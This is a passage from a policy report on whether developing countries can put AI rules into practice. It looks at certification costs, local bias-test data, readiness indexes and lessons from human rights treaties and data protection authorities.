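| **Total** | **$5,000** | **$21,000** |

On these assumptions, the lack of local auditors quadruples the price. Doing the follow-up audits remotely would save $6,000. Either price would be reasonable for a company about to win a large European contract, but too high for one that sells only to Tarvian shops.

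The certificate states its scope, which may be the whole company or one product. If the European employer also wants to know whether the software treats Tarvian-speaking applicants fairly, the certificate won't show it. Someone would have to test the software on a set of Tarvian CVs, and there may be no such set and no laboratory to run the test.

### The missing laboratory

Dias gives an example of how much work local test data can require. A widely used English set of questions for detecting bias in language models covers race, religion, disability and other characteristics, but not caste. Indian researchers who adapted it had to check and rewrite the questions, have people verify that they made sense in India, and translate them into seven languages. They also had people check the translations and devised new ways of scoring the answers. In a separate project, the Indian group Tattle Civic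 Tech worked with Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to write roughly 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sexual crimes.

Computing adds to the cost. HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford University, put 30 models through 42 scenarios. The researchers paid $38,001 for access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the freely available ones. At India's subsidised rate of 65 rupees an hour, and if the processors were comparable, those hours would cost

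$$19{,}500 \times 65 = 1{,}267{,}500 \text{ rupees}$$

or about £11,500. This is affordable for most governments, and a laboratory that tested one product would need only a small part of it. Many of the practitioners Dias interviewed nevertheless saw the lack of computing power as a major obstacle. They may be thinking of universities and civil society groups, which have to pay commercial prices.

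Privacy law can raise the cost further. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research group, told Dias that data protection rules had forced it to use complicated methods that keep personal data on local devices, when removing names and other identifying details would have been much cheaper. This is the group's interpretation of the law, and a data protection authority might disagree. The authority could issue written guidance on using personal data for testing at very little cost.

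### Peru and Singapore

Peru and Singapore have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but Singapore has taken more of the steps that should follow. It has also adopted the standard for auditors, as *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (Singapore Standards, 2025), and it is a participating member of SC 42, according to *Participation in international standardisation*, a list from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator.

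| | Peru | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| National edition of 42001 | Yes, 2025 | Yes |
| National edition of 42006 | Not found | Yes, 2025 |
| Accredited certifiers for 42001 | Not found | Not found |
| Certificates issued | Not found | Not found |
| Place in the drafting committee | Not found | Participating member |

Countries with missing numbers may still have certifiers and certificates. Nobody seems to have a complete count of certificates for any country. A global database exists, but Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, tells certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that they need not use it and that publishing certificate data there may be unlawful. A government that wanted to know whether anyone used its new standard would have to ask the certifiers itself and publish the answer.

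By July 2025, Peru's Inacal had accredited 412 bodies to certify, inspect and test in fields such as food, mining and manufacturing. Multinationals such as France's Bureau Veritas also operate there. Its *Mecanismos Generales de Control* (2026) describes how its Peruvian company certifies management systems, and its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* advertises accredited AI certificates, though it is not clear whether the Lima office can issue them. Peru's difficulty is probably a shortage of people who understand AI within its certification bodies, more than a shortage of the bodies themselves.

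Peruvian ministries could create some of the demand that would persuade certifiers to train such people, because the decree already obliges them to use the standard. For now, a ministry can comply by writing its own documents. If the government required an outside audit for high-risk systems, certifiers would have a reason to hire, but the ministries would have to pay for the audits from their existing budgets.

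### What practitioners told the Partnership on AI

Dias studied assurance, which she defines as assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. She drew on published research, consulted a working group that included staff from Microsoft, Mastercard and Britain's AI Security Institute, and interviewed 20 practitioners working in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa.

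She found that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI, partly because people do not yet understand standards such as 42001 well. Training is expensive and rare, and skilled people emigrate for better pay. Demand is also low because few companies in these countries develop AI and most governments do not require assurance. One interviewee said that the companies that have their systems assessed are mainly those with international clients, because of rules in richer markets, such as the EU's AI Act.

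These interviews are good evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist, but not of how common each one is. The finding on certification bodies comes from a single interviewee. The practitioners came from civil society, universities and assurance firms, and the firms would profit if governments required more assurance. Dias's comparison of national budgets also needs care, because she puts the American safety institute's 2025 allocation at $82 million, about eight times the yearly sum that the Associated Press later reported.

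Dias recommends that countries unable to test many systems begin with organisational practices and professional expertise. This is reasonable, because an auditor can check in a few days whether a bank has made anyone responsible for its credit-scoring system, and a bank that hasn't is unlikely to notice discrimination. But a government may count certificates and never start testing. A ministry could guard against this by asking suppliers of high-risk systems for a test report as well as a certificate, even if the first reports cover only a few hundred questions.

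### Do imported standards shut out local needs?

Bhatti and Dhar both complain that poorer countries must follow AI laws they did not write, and the same complaint applies to standards. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme hopes for global standards that are "negotiated rather than inherited". Dias warns that overly technical standards could exclude methods that rely on local knowledge, and that strict professional requirements could put local assessors out of business, since many lack internationally recognised credentials. ISO, IEC and the UN's telecoms agency acknowledged part of this concern in a 2025 statement from Seoul, committing to include social as well as technical aspects in their standards.

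The criticism applies much better to test standards than to 42001. If a bias test leaves out caste, a recruitment tool can pass it and still discriminate against lower-caste applicants. 42001 requires a company to identify the risks of its own systems but does not list the groups to consider, so an Indian company can include caste and a Peruvian one can include Quechua speakers. A careless company can also leave them out. A standards body could publish a short national guide listing the groups and languages companies should consider, without changing the international text.

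The opposite argument is that international standards help companies export. Promperú, Peru's export agency, says that ISO 9001 certification sets a company apart from uncertified suppliers, and the same could become true of 42001. Schwab and colleagues report that some practitioners think voluntary commitments may gradually become market expectations that work much like regulation. If so, certified companies will have an advantage, and companies in countries without certifiers will pay more to get certified. This is plausible and fits what Dias heard about companies with international clients. However, no study has been found that measures whether 42001 certification has increased exports.

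A 42001 certificate will be of limited help to an exporter in the EU, because the AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements. The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but a year later the European standards bodies were still aiming for late 2026. The postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems gives them more time.

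ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these harmonised standards. The European bodies are writing their own standard for quality management because the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas 42001 lets an organisation weigh risks against its own objectives. A Tarvian company with a certificate would already have some of the records and procedures it needs, but it would still have to show that its recruitment software complied with the Act. It cannot know exactly how much work remains until the European standards are final.

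## Does form become function? Cross-country data and the record of earlier copied institutions

The countries discussed above are a small, hand-picked group, so they can't show how often governments adopt AI rules without carrying them out. Several datasets now cover many more countries, and although none covers all five questions of the capacity test, the best at least include indicators of action after the announcement. Human rights treaties, data protection authorities and cybersecurity programmes spread between countries in a similar way, and some are old enough to show what happens to copied institutions after ten or twenty years.

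### How often governments act on what they adopt

The largest dataset is the Global Index on Responsible AI. For the 2026 edition, Adams and colleagues had researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions answer a long questionnaire using public evidence dated between November 2023 and September 2025. The researchers found 376 frameworks, a term that includes laws, strategies, guidelines and some drafts. They recorded which of 17 topics each framework covered, from children's rights to public procurement, and whether the government had done anything about those topics.

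The index counts each topic in each country as one case, so a strategy that covers transparency and children's rights produces two cases. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases with an active framework worldwide, and in 45 per cent of those in the Global South, which here means developing economies. Binding rules covered 22 per cent of cases in the Global South and 58 per cent in the Global North.

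The 55 per cent figure may be too high, because a case counts if the government has taken just one action of any kind. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had held training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. A ministry that ran a single workshop on transparency could therefore count as implementing its transparency rules, even if no company had disclosed anything.

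The figure may also be too low. The researchers counted only what they could verify publicly, so they would miss an inspector who persuaded a bank to fix its software without announcing it. They treated the EU's AI Act as a binding framework in all 21 EU countries they assessed, but looked for implementation only at national level, where most members had yet to name their authorities. Many of the frameworks were also new. Between the two editions of the index, the average Southern country went from covering 2.5 topics to 4.7, so nearly half of its cases were less than two years old when the evidence period ended. In the North, where the average rose from 8.2 to 11.1, about a quarter were that new. Some of the gap between North and South may therefore reflect how long the frameworks have existed.

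The index can't yet show whether implementation improves as frameworks get older. The first edition recorded whether a framework existed and was binding, but gave much less detail about what governments did with it. The third edition will use evidence up to September 2027, which should allow a proper comparison.

Between editions of the index, countries gained binding rules in 76 cases, 67 in the North and nine in the South. The EU AI Act accounts for 51 of the Northern cases. Without it, the gap would narrow to 16 against nine, although the index covers 98 Southern countries and far fewer Northern ones.

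### Twenty jurisdictions, clause by clause

Schwab and colleagues studied fewer places in more detail. They chose twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Kenya, Peru, Britain and the EU, and read their laws, guidance, strategies and bills as they stood on 30 July 2026. From 101 documents they extracted 382 provisions on general-purpose AI. The provisions covered assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

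Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. This matches the index's figure for the Global South only by coincidence, since the twenty jurisdictions include many rich countries and the two studies count different things. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's lead partly reflects their method, because they took some of their categories from the AI Act. They also picked the sample to cover a range of regions and languages, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

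The documents named 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Governments had created 31 of these specifically for AI, but only four had enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two Emirati bodies and Kenya's AI Commissioner, who exists only in a bill. Lawyers disagree about what one of the Emirati bodies can enforce, so even four may be too high. Of the 113 older bodies, roughly 65 had enforcement powers. A country's authority over AI is therefore more likely to lie with its bank supervisor or data protection authority than with a new AI institution.

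Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability. Their mapping therefore answers the capacity test's first question, on legal basis, for twenty jurisdictions, but not most of the other questions.

Legal form can also make rules look weaker than they are. Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because they want government contracts. Another expert said that Chile's consumer agency only recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now comply. The United Arab Emirates' central bank has issued AI guidance that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. These accounts come from a handful of experts, so we can't tell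 how common such compliance is. In the Japanese and Emirati examples, at least, the agency giving the advice already had other power over the companies.

Binding rules can also be weaker than they look. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, notes that a binding provision may depend on later guidance and on an institution with enough authority to apply it. It recommends judging a country by its laws, guidance and institutions together rather than by its best-known document.

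### What national strategies promise

National AI strategies are the most widely copied documents in AI governance. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched every country and found that 95 had published a strategy by the end of 2025. They coded 74 national strategies, scoring each goal, approach or principle as one if the text mentioned it and zero if it did not.

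| Item | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Build national capacity | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies proposed public consultations, and fewer than 30 concentrated on legislation or regulation. Governments mostly agree on aims that few people would oppose, and differ on those that would create rights or duties. Fifty-nine strategies can't all produce an AI leader, so for many countries leadership is probably more an ambition than a plan.

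A score of one does not measure money or staff, and a passing mention counts as much as a funded programme. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, similarly warns that policy texts are a better guide to intentions than to implementation. The sample also leaves out strategies not in English, which probably excludes much of French-speaking Africa and Latin America, and it counts updated strategies separately.

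Similarity does not prove copying either. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies matched their regional strategy more closely than national strategies in the EU or the Nordic and Baltic countries matched theirs. But the African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, after Rwanda and several other members had written their own. The regional text may have followed the national ones, or the same advisers may have worked on both.

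### What readiness rankings reward

The Global Index turns its evidence into a score out of 100. A country's score is 60 per cent AI policy ($P$), 10 per cent civil society engagement ($C$) and 30 per cent general conditions such as the rule of law ($E$):

$$0.6P + 0.1C + 0.3E$$

The policy score counts government action, but also whether a country has a framework, whether it is binding and how many topics it covers. If Peru issued enough new rules to raise its policy score by 20 points, its total would rise by 12 points and it would move from 34th place to 14th, even if it hired no one.

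Peru benefited from the timing of its AI decree, which the government published three weeks before the index's evidence period ended. Adams and colleagues credited the decree with binding coverage of 13 topics, the widest in the Global South, although it did not take effect until January 2026.

The next table compares the index with this report's findings on published evaluations of AI systems.

| Country | Rank | Total score | AI policy score | Published evaluations |
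|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 33 | 50.2 | 50.3 | Not found |
| Peru | 34 | 50.1 | 48.5 | Not found |
| Nigeria | 38 | 45.9 | 51.2 | Not found |
| Singapore | 40 | 45.2 | 36.8 | Led the test in ten languages |
| India | 46 | 41.8 | 40.0 | Not found |
| Kenya | 50 | 39.5 | 38.2 | Shared in two joint tests |
| Rwanda | 66 | 33.6 | 28.5 | Not found |

Singapore has one of the most active AI testing programmes in the world, but it ranks below three countries with no published evaluation. Its rank reflects what the index is designed to measure, which is whether governments protect people's rights. Singapore scores only 3.3 out of 100 for civil society engagement, for example. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for a donor or investor looking for governments able to test AI.

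The 2025 AGILE Index, from a group of Chinese research institutes, scored 40 countries on AI development, the conditions for governing AI, the governance measures in place and how effective those measures are. A country with a large AI industry can score well on AI development even if its regulators are weak, whereas the Global Index gives no points for industry.

Different aims are one reason why such rankings agree so weakly. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, cite a comparison of seven AI readiness indexes whose average correlations ranged from 33 to 47 per cent. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, squaring them gives the share of the variation in one index that another accounts for:

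$$0.33^2 \approx 0.11 \qquad 0.47^2 \approx 0.22$$

Countries' scores on one index typically account for only 11 to 22 per cent of the differences in their scores on another. Because the indices agree so little, many governments will be able to find one that ranks them well. When a government judges its AI policy by such a ranking, as Rwanda does, officials have a reason to work on whatever the index counts.

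### Human rights treaties

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui looked for a gap between form and function in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They compared the human rights treaties that governments had ratified with yearly ratings of state repression, such as torture and political imprisonment, from 1976 to 1999. Governments that ratified more treaties did not become less repressive, and some became more so. But repression tended to fall in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations.

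They called this the "paradox of empty promises". Ratifying a treaty brings a government international approval, and almost nobody can punish it for breaking the treaty, so ratification can serve as cover. But activists can publicly press the government to keep its promise, which is easier if they have allies and an audience abroad.

In a follow-up study in 2007, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that treaties made almost no difference in the most repressive states, even many years after ratification. Beth Simmons was more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people had abuses to complain about and some chance of winning in court or through a campaign.

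Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, looking harder for abuses and classifying more acts as torture, so the same conduct would earn a worse rating in 1999 than in 1976. After correcting for this, he found that governments' behaviour had improved and that ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better treatment. Similarly, if the Global Index's researchers demand stronger evidence of implementation in each edition, a country that is slowly improving may seem to stand still.

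### Data protection authorities

Data protection is a closer parallel to AI regulation, because the EU's law was again a common model and governments needed a specialised office to enforce it. By early 2023, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with a data privacy law. But having a law does not mean a country has a working authority, and the time between the two has varied widely.

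| | Law adopted | Authority began work | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Kenya | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates (mainland) | 2021 | Not fully operational by June 2026 | Not found |

South Africa brought most of its data protection law into force only in 2020 and gave organisations another year to comply. In July 2023 the regulator imposed its first fine, 5 million rand (about $270,000), on the justice ministry, which had let security software licences lapse before a cyberattack and then failed to obey an order to fix the problems. In 2017 the regulator could not yet enforce most of the law, so anyone who applied the capacity test to it then might reasonably have called it a façade.

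Kenya imposed the first fine under its data protection law three years after passing it. The law created a commissioner with her own office, and people soon had reason to complain to her because some lending apps copied borrowers' phone contacts and harassed their friends and relatives when a payment was late. The commissioner first fined a phone company that had used someone's photograph in its advertising without permission, and later fined lenders.

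Three countries are too few to establish why the UAE mainland's office stalled while the other two began to work. A first fine shows that an authority can punish someone, but it doesn't show that people's data are safe. It is also little evidence of technical skill, since establishing that a ministry's licences had expired didn't require testing an algorithm. Technical staff have been scarce even in the EU. In 2020 the browser company Brave, which brings privacy complaints against larger rivals, found that only a handful of national authorities there had more than ten technical specialists. A government that gives AI supervision to its data protection authority gets a body with legal powers and experience of handling complaints, but it will probably still have to hire engineers.

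### Cybersecurity capacity programmes

Cybersecurity has a longer history of assessments like those now common in AI. The best-known is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, developed at Oxford. Officials, companies and civil society groups discuss five areas in workshops, including law, training and public awareness. The assessors then place the country at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". Albayaydh and Flechais write that the model's developers and partners have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and that scores from assessments of this kind influence hundreds of millions of dollars in donor spending.

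Albayaydh and Flechais, who draw partly on experience of carrying out these assessments, argue that the scores measure institutions but give little indication of whom they reach. A country can score well on public awareness because it has run a national campaign, regardless of how many people noticed or understood it. They cite case studies of Uganda in which formal progress outpaced change in practice.

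Their own evidence comes mainly from research on "smart" devices in Jordanian homes. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker there may not know that a camera in the living room sends pictures to her employer's phone, or where to complain if she does. Albayaydh and Flechais found the same problem in China, where the 26 migrant domestic workers they studied could not in practice use the data protection law that covered them.

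This is a fair criticism of how people use the scores, but it does not prove that the programmes failed. A national team that responds to cyberattacks can protect a hospital's network even if no patient has heard of the team. The criticism is more serious where protection depends on people complaining, as it often does in AI. Researchers could test awareness in a country with an AI law by asking a few hundred people who had been refused loans whether they knew that software had been involved and where they could challenge the decision. Such a survey would cost little compared with founding an authority, and a ministry could not easily improve the results by publishing another strategy.

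### What the copies that gained force had in common

The copied institutions that gained some force usually had people outside the government who used them. Activists quoted treaties at the governments that had signed them, and borrowers complained about lenders to Kenya's commissioner. Adams and colleagues found working arrangements for civil society groups to take part in AI governance in only 36 of 135 countries. AI laws will also have fewer outside users if people don't know that an algorithm has affected them. A duty to tell people when software has helped to refuse them a loan or a benefit may therefore do more to give an AI law force than its wording suggests, because those people could then complain.

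It also helped if a regulator could act without asking the ministry that had announced the policy. South Africa's regulator could fine the justice ministry, and Kenya's commissioner could fine a company based on one person's complaint. Bank supervisors have a further advantage because they already have contact with the firms, have staff to follow up and can revoke licences. This is probably why some of the most effective AI rules in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues are technically only guidance from financial regulators.

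All of this took years, from three in Kenya to ten in South Africa. Most of the AI bodies in this report are less than three years old, so their lack of results is weak evidence of failure. But the treaties and the Emirati data office suggest that waiting may not be enough. The new EU members whose labour laws became "dead letters" also had years to build inspectorates.

We can't be sure that these conditions caused the improvement. Active courts, a free press and independent regulators tend to occur together, and countries that have them may carry out many kinds of law better for reasons unrelated to any one institution. The pattern still helps us decide what to look for. A new AI office that receives complaints and has ruled against its own government at least once is more promising than one with a higher rank in an index.

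### Is weak bargaining power the real problem?

AI rules may stay soft because governments depend on foreign suppliers, rather than because they lack capacity. In his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar argues that governments in the Global South know how to write binding laws but rely on foreign companies for models, chips and data centres. Governments that can't replace these suppliers have good reason not to threaten them. In the other foreword, Robert Opp names weak bargaining power alongside shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff.

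A lack of capacity doesn't explain soft rules very well. A parliament can pass a binding law without any engineers, and Peru's government issued a binding decree without new funding. Capacity matters more later, when somebody has to apply the law.

Bargaining power better explains whom the rules reach. According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU and South Korea have general laws in force that require developers of advanced models to assess the models' risks. Elsewhere, duties fall mostly on banks, platforms, public bodies and other users of AI that a government can easily reach. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 concern what a system can do.

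The size of a market affects what its regulator can risk. In 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following April. Meta had told the court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but both were still running there months later. Nigeria has more than 200 million people. The same threat would be much more frightening for a country of two million, which Meta could leave at almost no cost.

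But weak bargaining power can't be the whole explanation, because governments are also reluctant to bind themselves. Only 18 per cent of the countries in the Global Index require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, the lowest figure for any of its 17 topics. A government doesn't need a foreign company's permission to list the systems its ministries use, although some suppliers might object to publishing details of their software. Just 26 per cent have rules for buying AI fairly and accountably, even though a buyer usually has more influence before signing a contract than afterwards.

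Rich countries don't fit the explanation well either. Japan and Switzerland have more bargaining power than Kenya, but neither has a binding rule in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues. Some of the most demanding proposals came from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. None of those bills had become law by the end of July 2026. Outside pressure may be one reason, but there were also objections at home. Kenyan senators worried about local start-ups. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups criticised the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not backed it.

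Schwab and colleagues offer a third explanation for one part of the problem, the failure outside the EU to act on evaluations. They describe this as a gap in authority, not capability, because governments have set up evaluation bodies without giving them power. This describes Britain well. It is less convincing for India, whose institute they count among these bodies although it has no known director or technical staff. Since they did not measure staff, they can't rule out that some of the institutes lack both authority and capability.

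Many governments may prefer soft rules. Adams and colleagues note that developing countries are trying to attract investment and build their own AI industries, and ministers may believe that binding rules would get in the way. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government doesn't want strict rules or is afraid to impose them.

Researchers could partly separate the effect of weak bargaining power from that of preference or domestic politics by comparing rules within the same country. If bargaining power were the main obstacle, a government should readily bind its own ministries and local companies but be lenient with foreign developers. If it is equally lenient with everyone, preference or domestic politics is the likelier reason. The low figures for public disclosure and procurement suggest that many governments are lenient with everyone, though the index's published averages don't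 show how many.

The explanations also call for different remedies. A shortage of inspectors requires training and salaries, while weak bargaining power calls for alliances. Several small countries could, for example, set the same conditions for the AI systems their governments buy. A supplier could ignore one ministry that demanded a test report in the local language, but would find it harder to turn down ten. The ministries would then need someone who could judge the report's quality.
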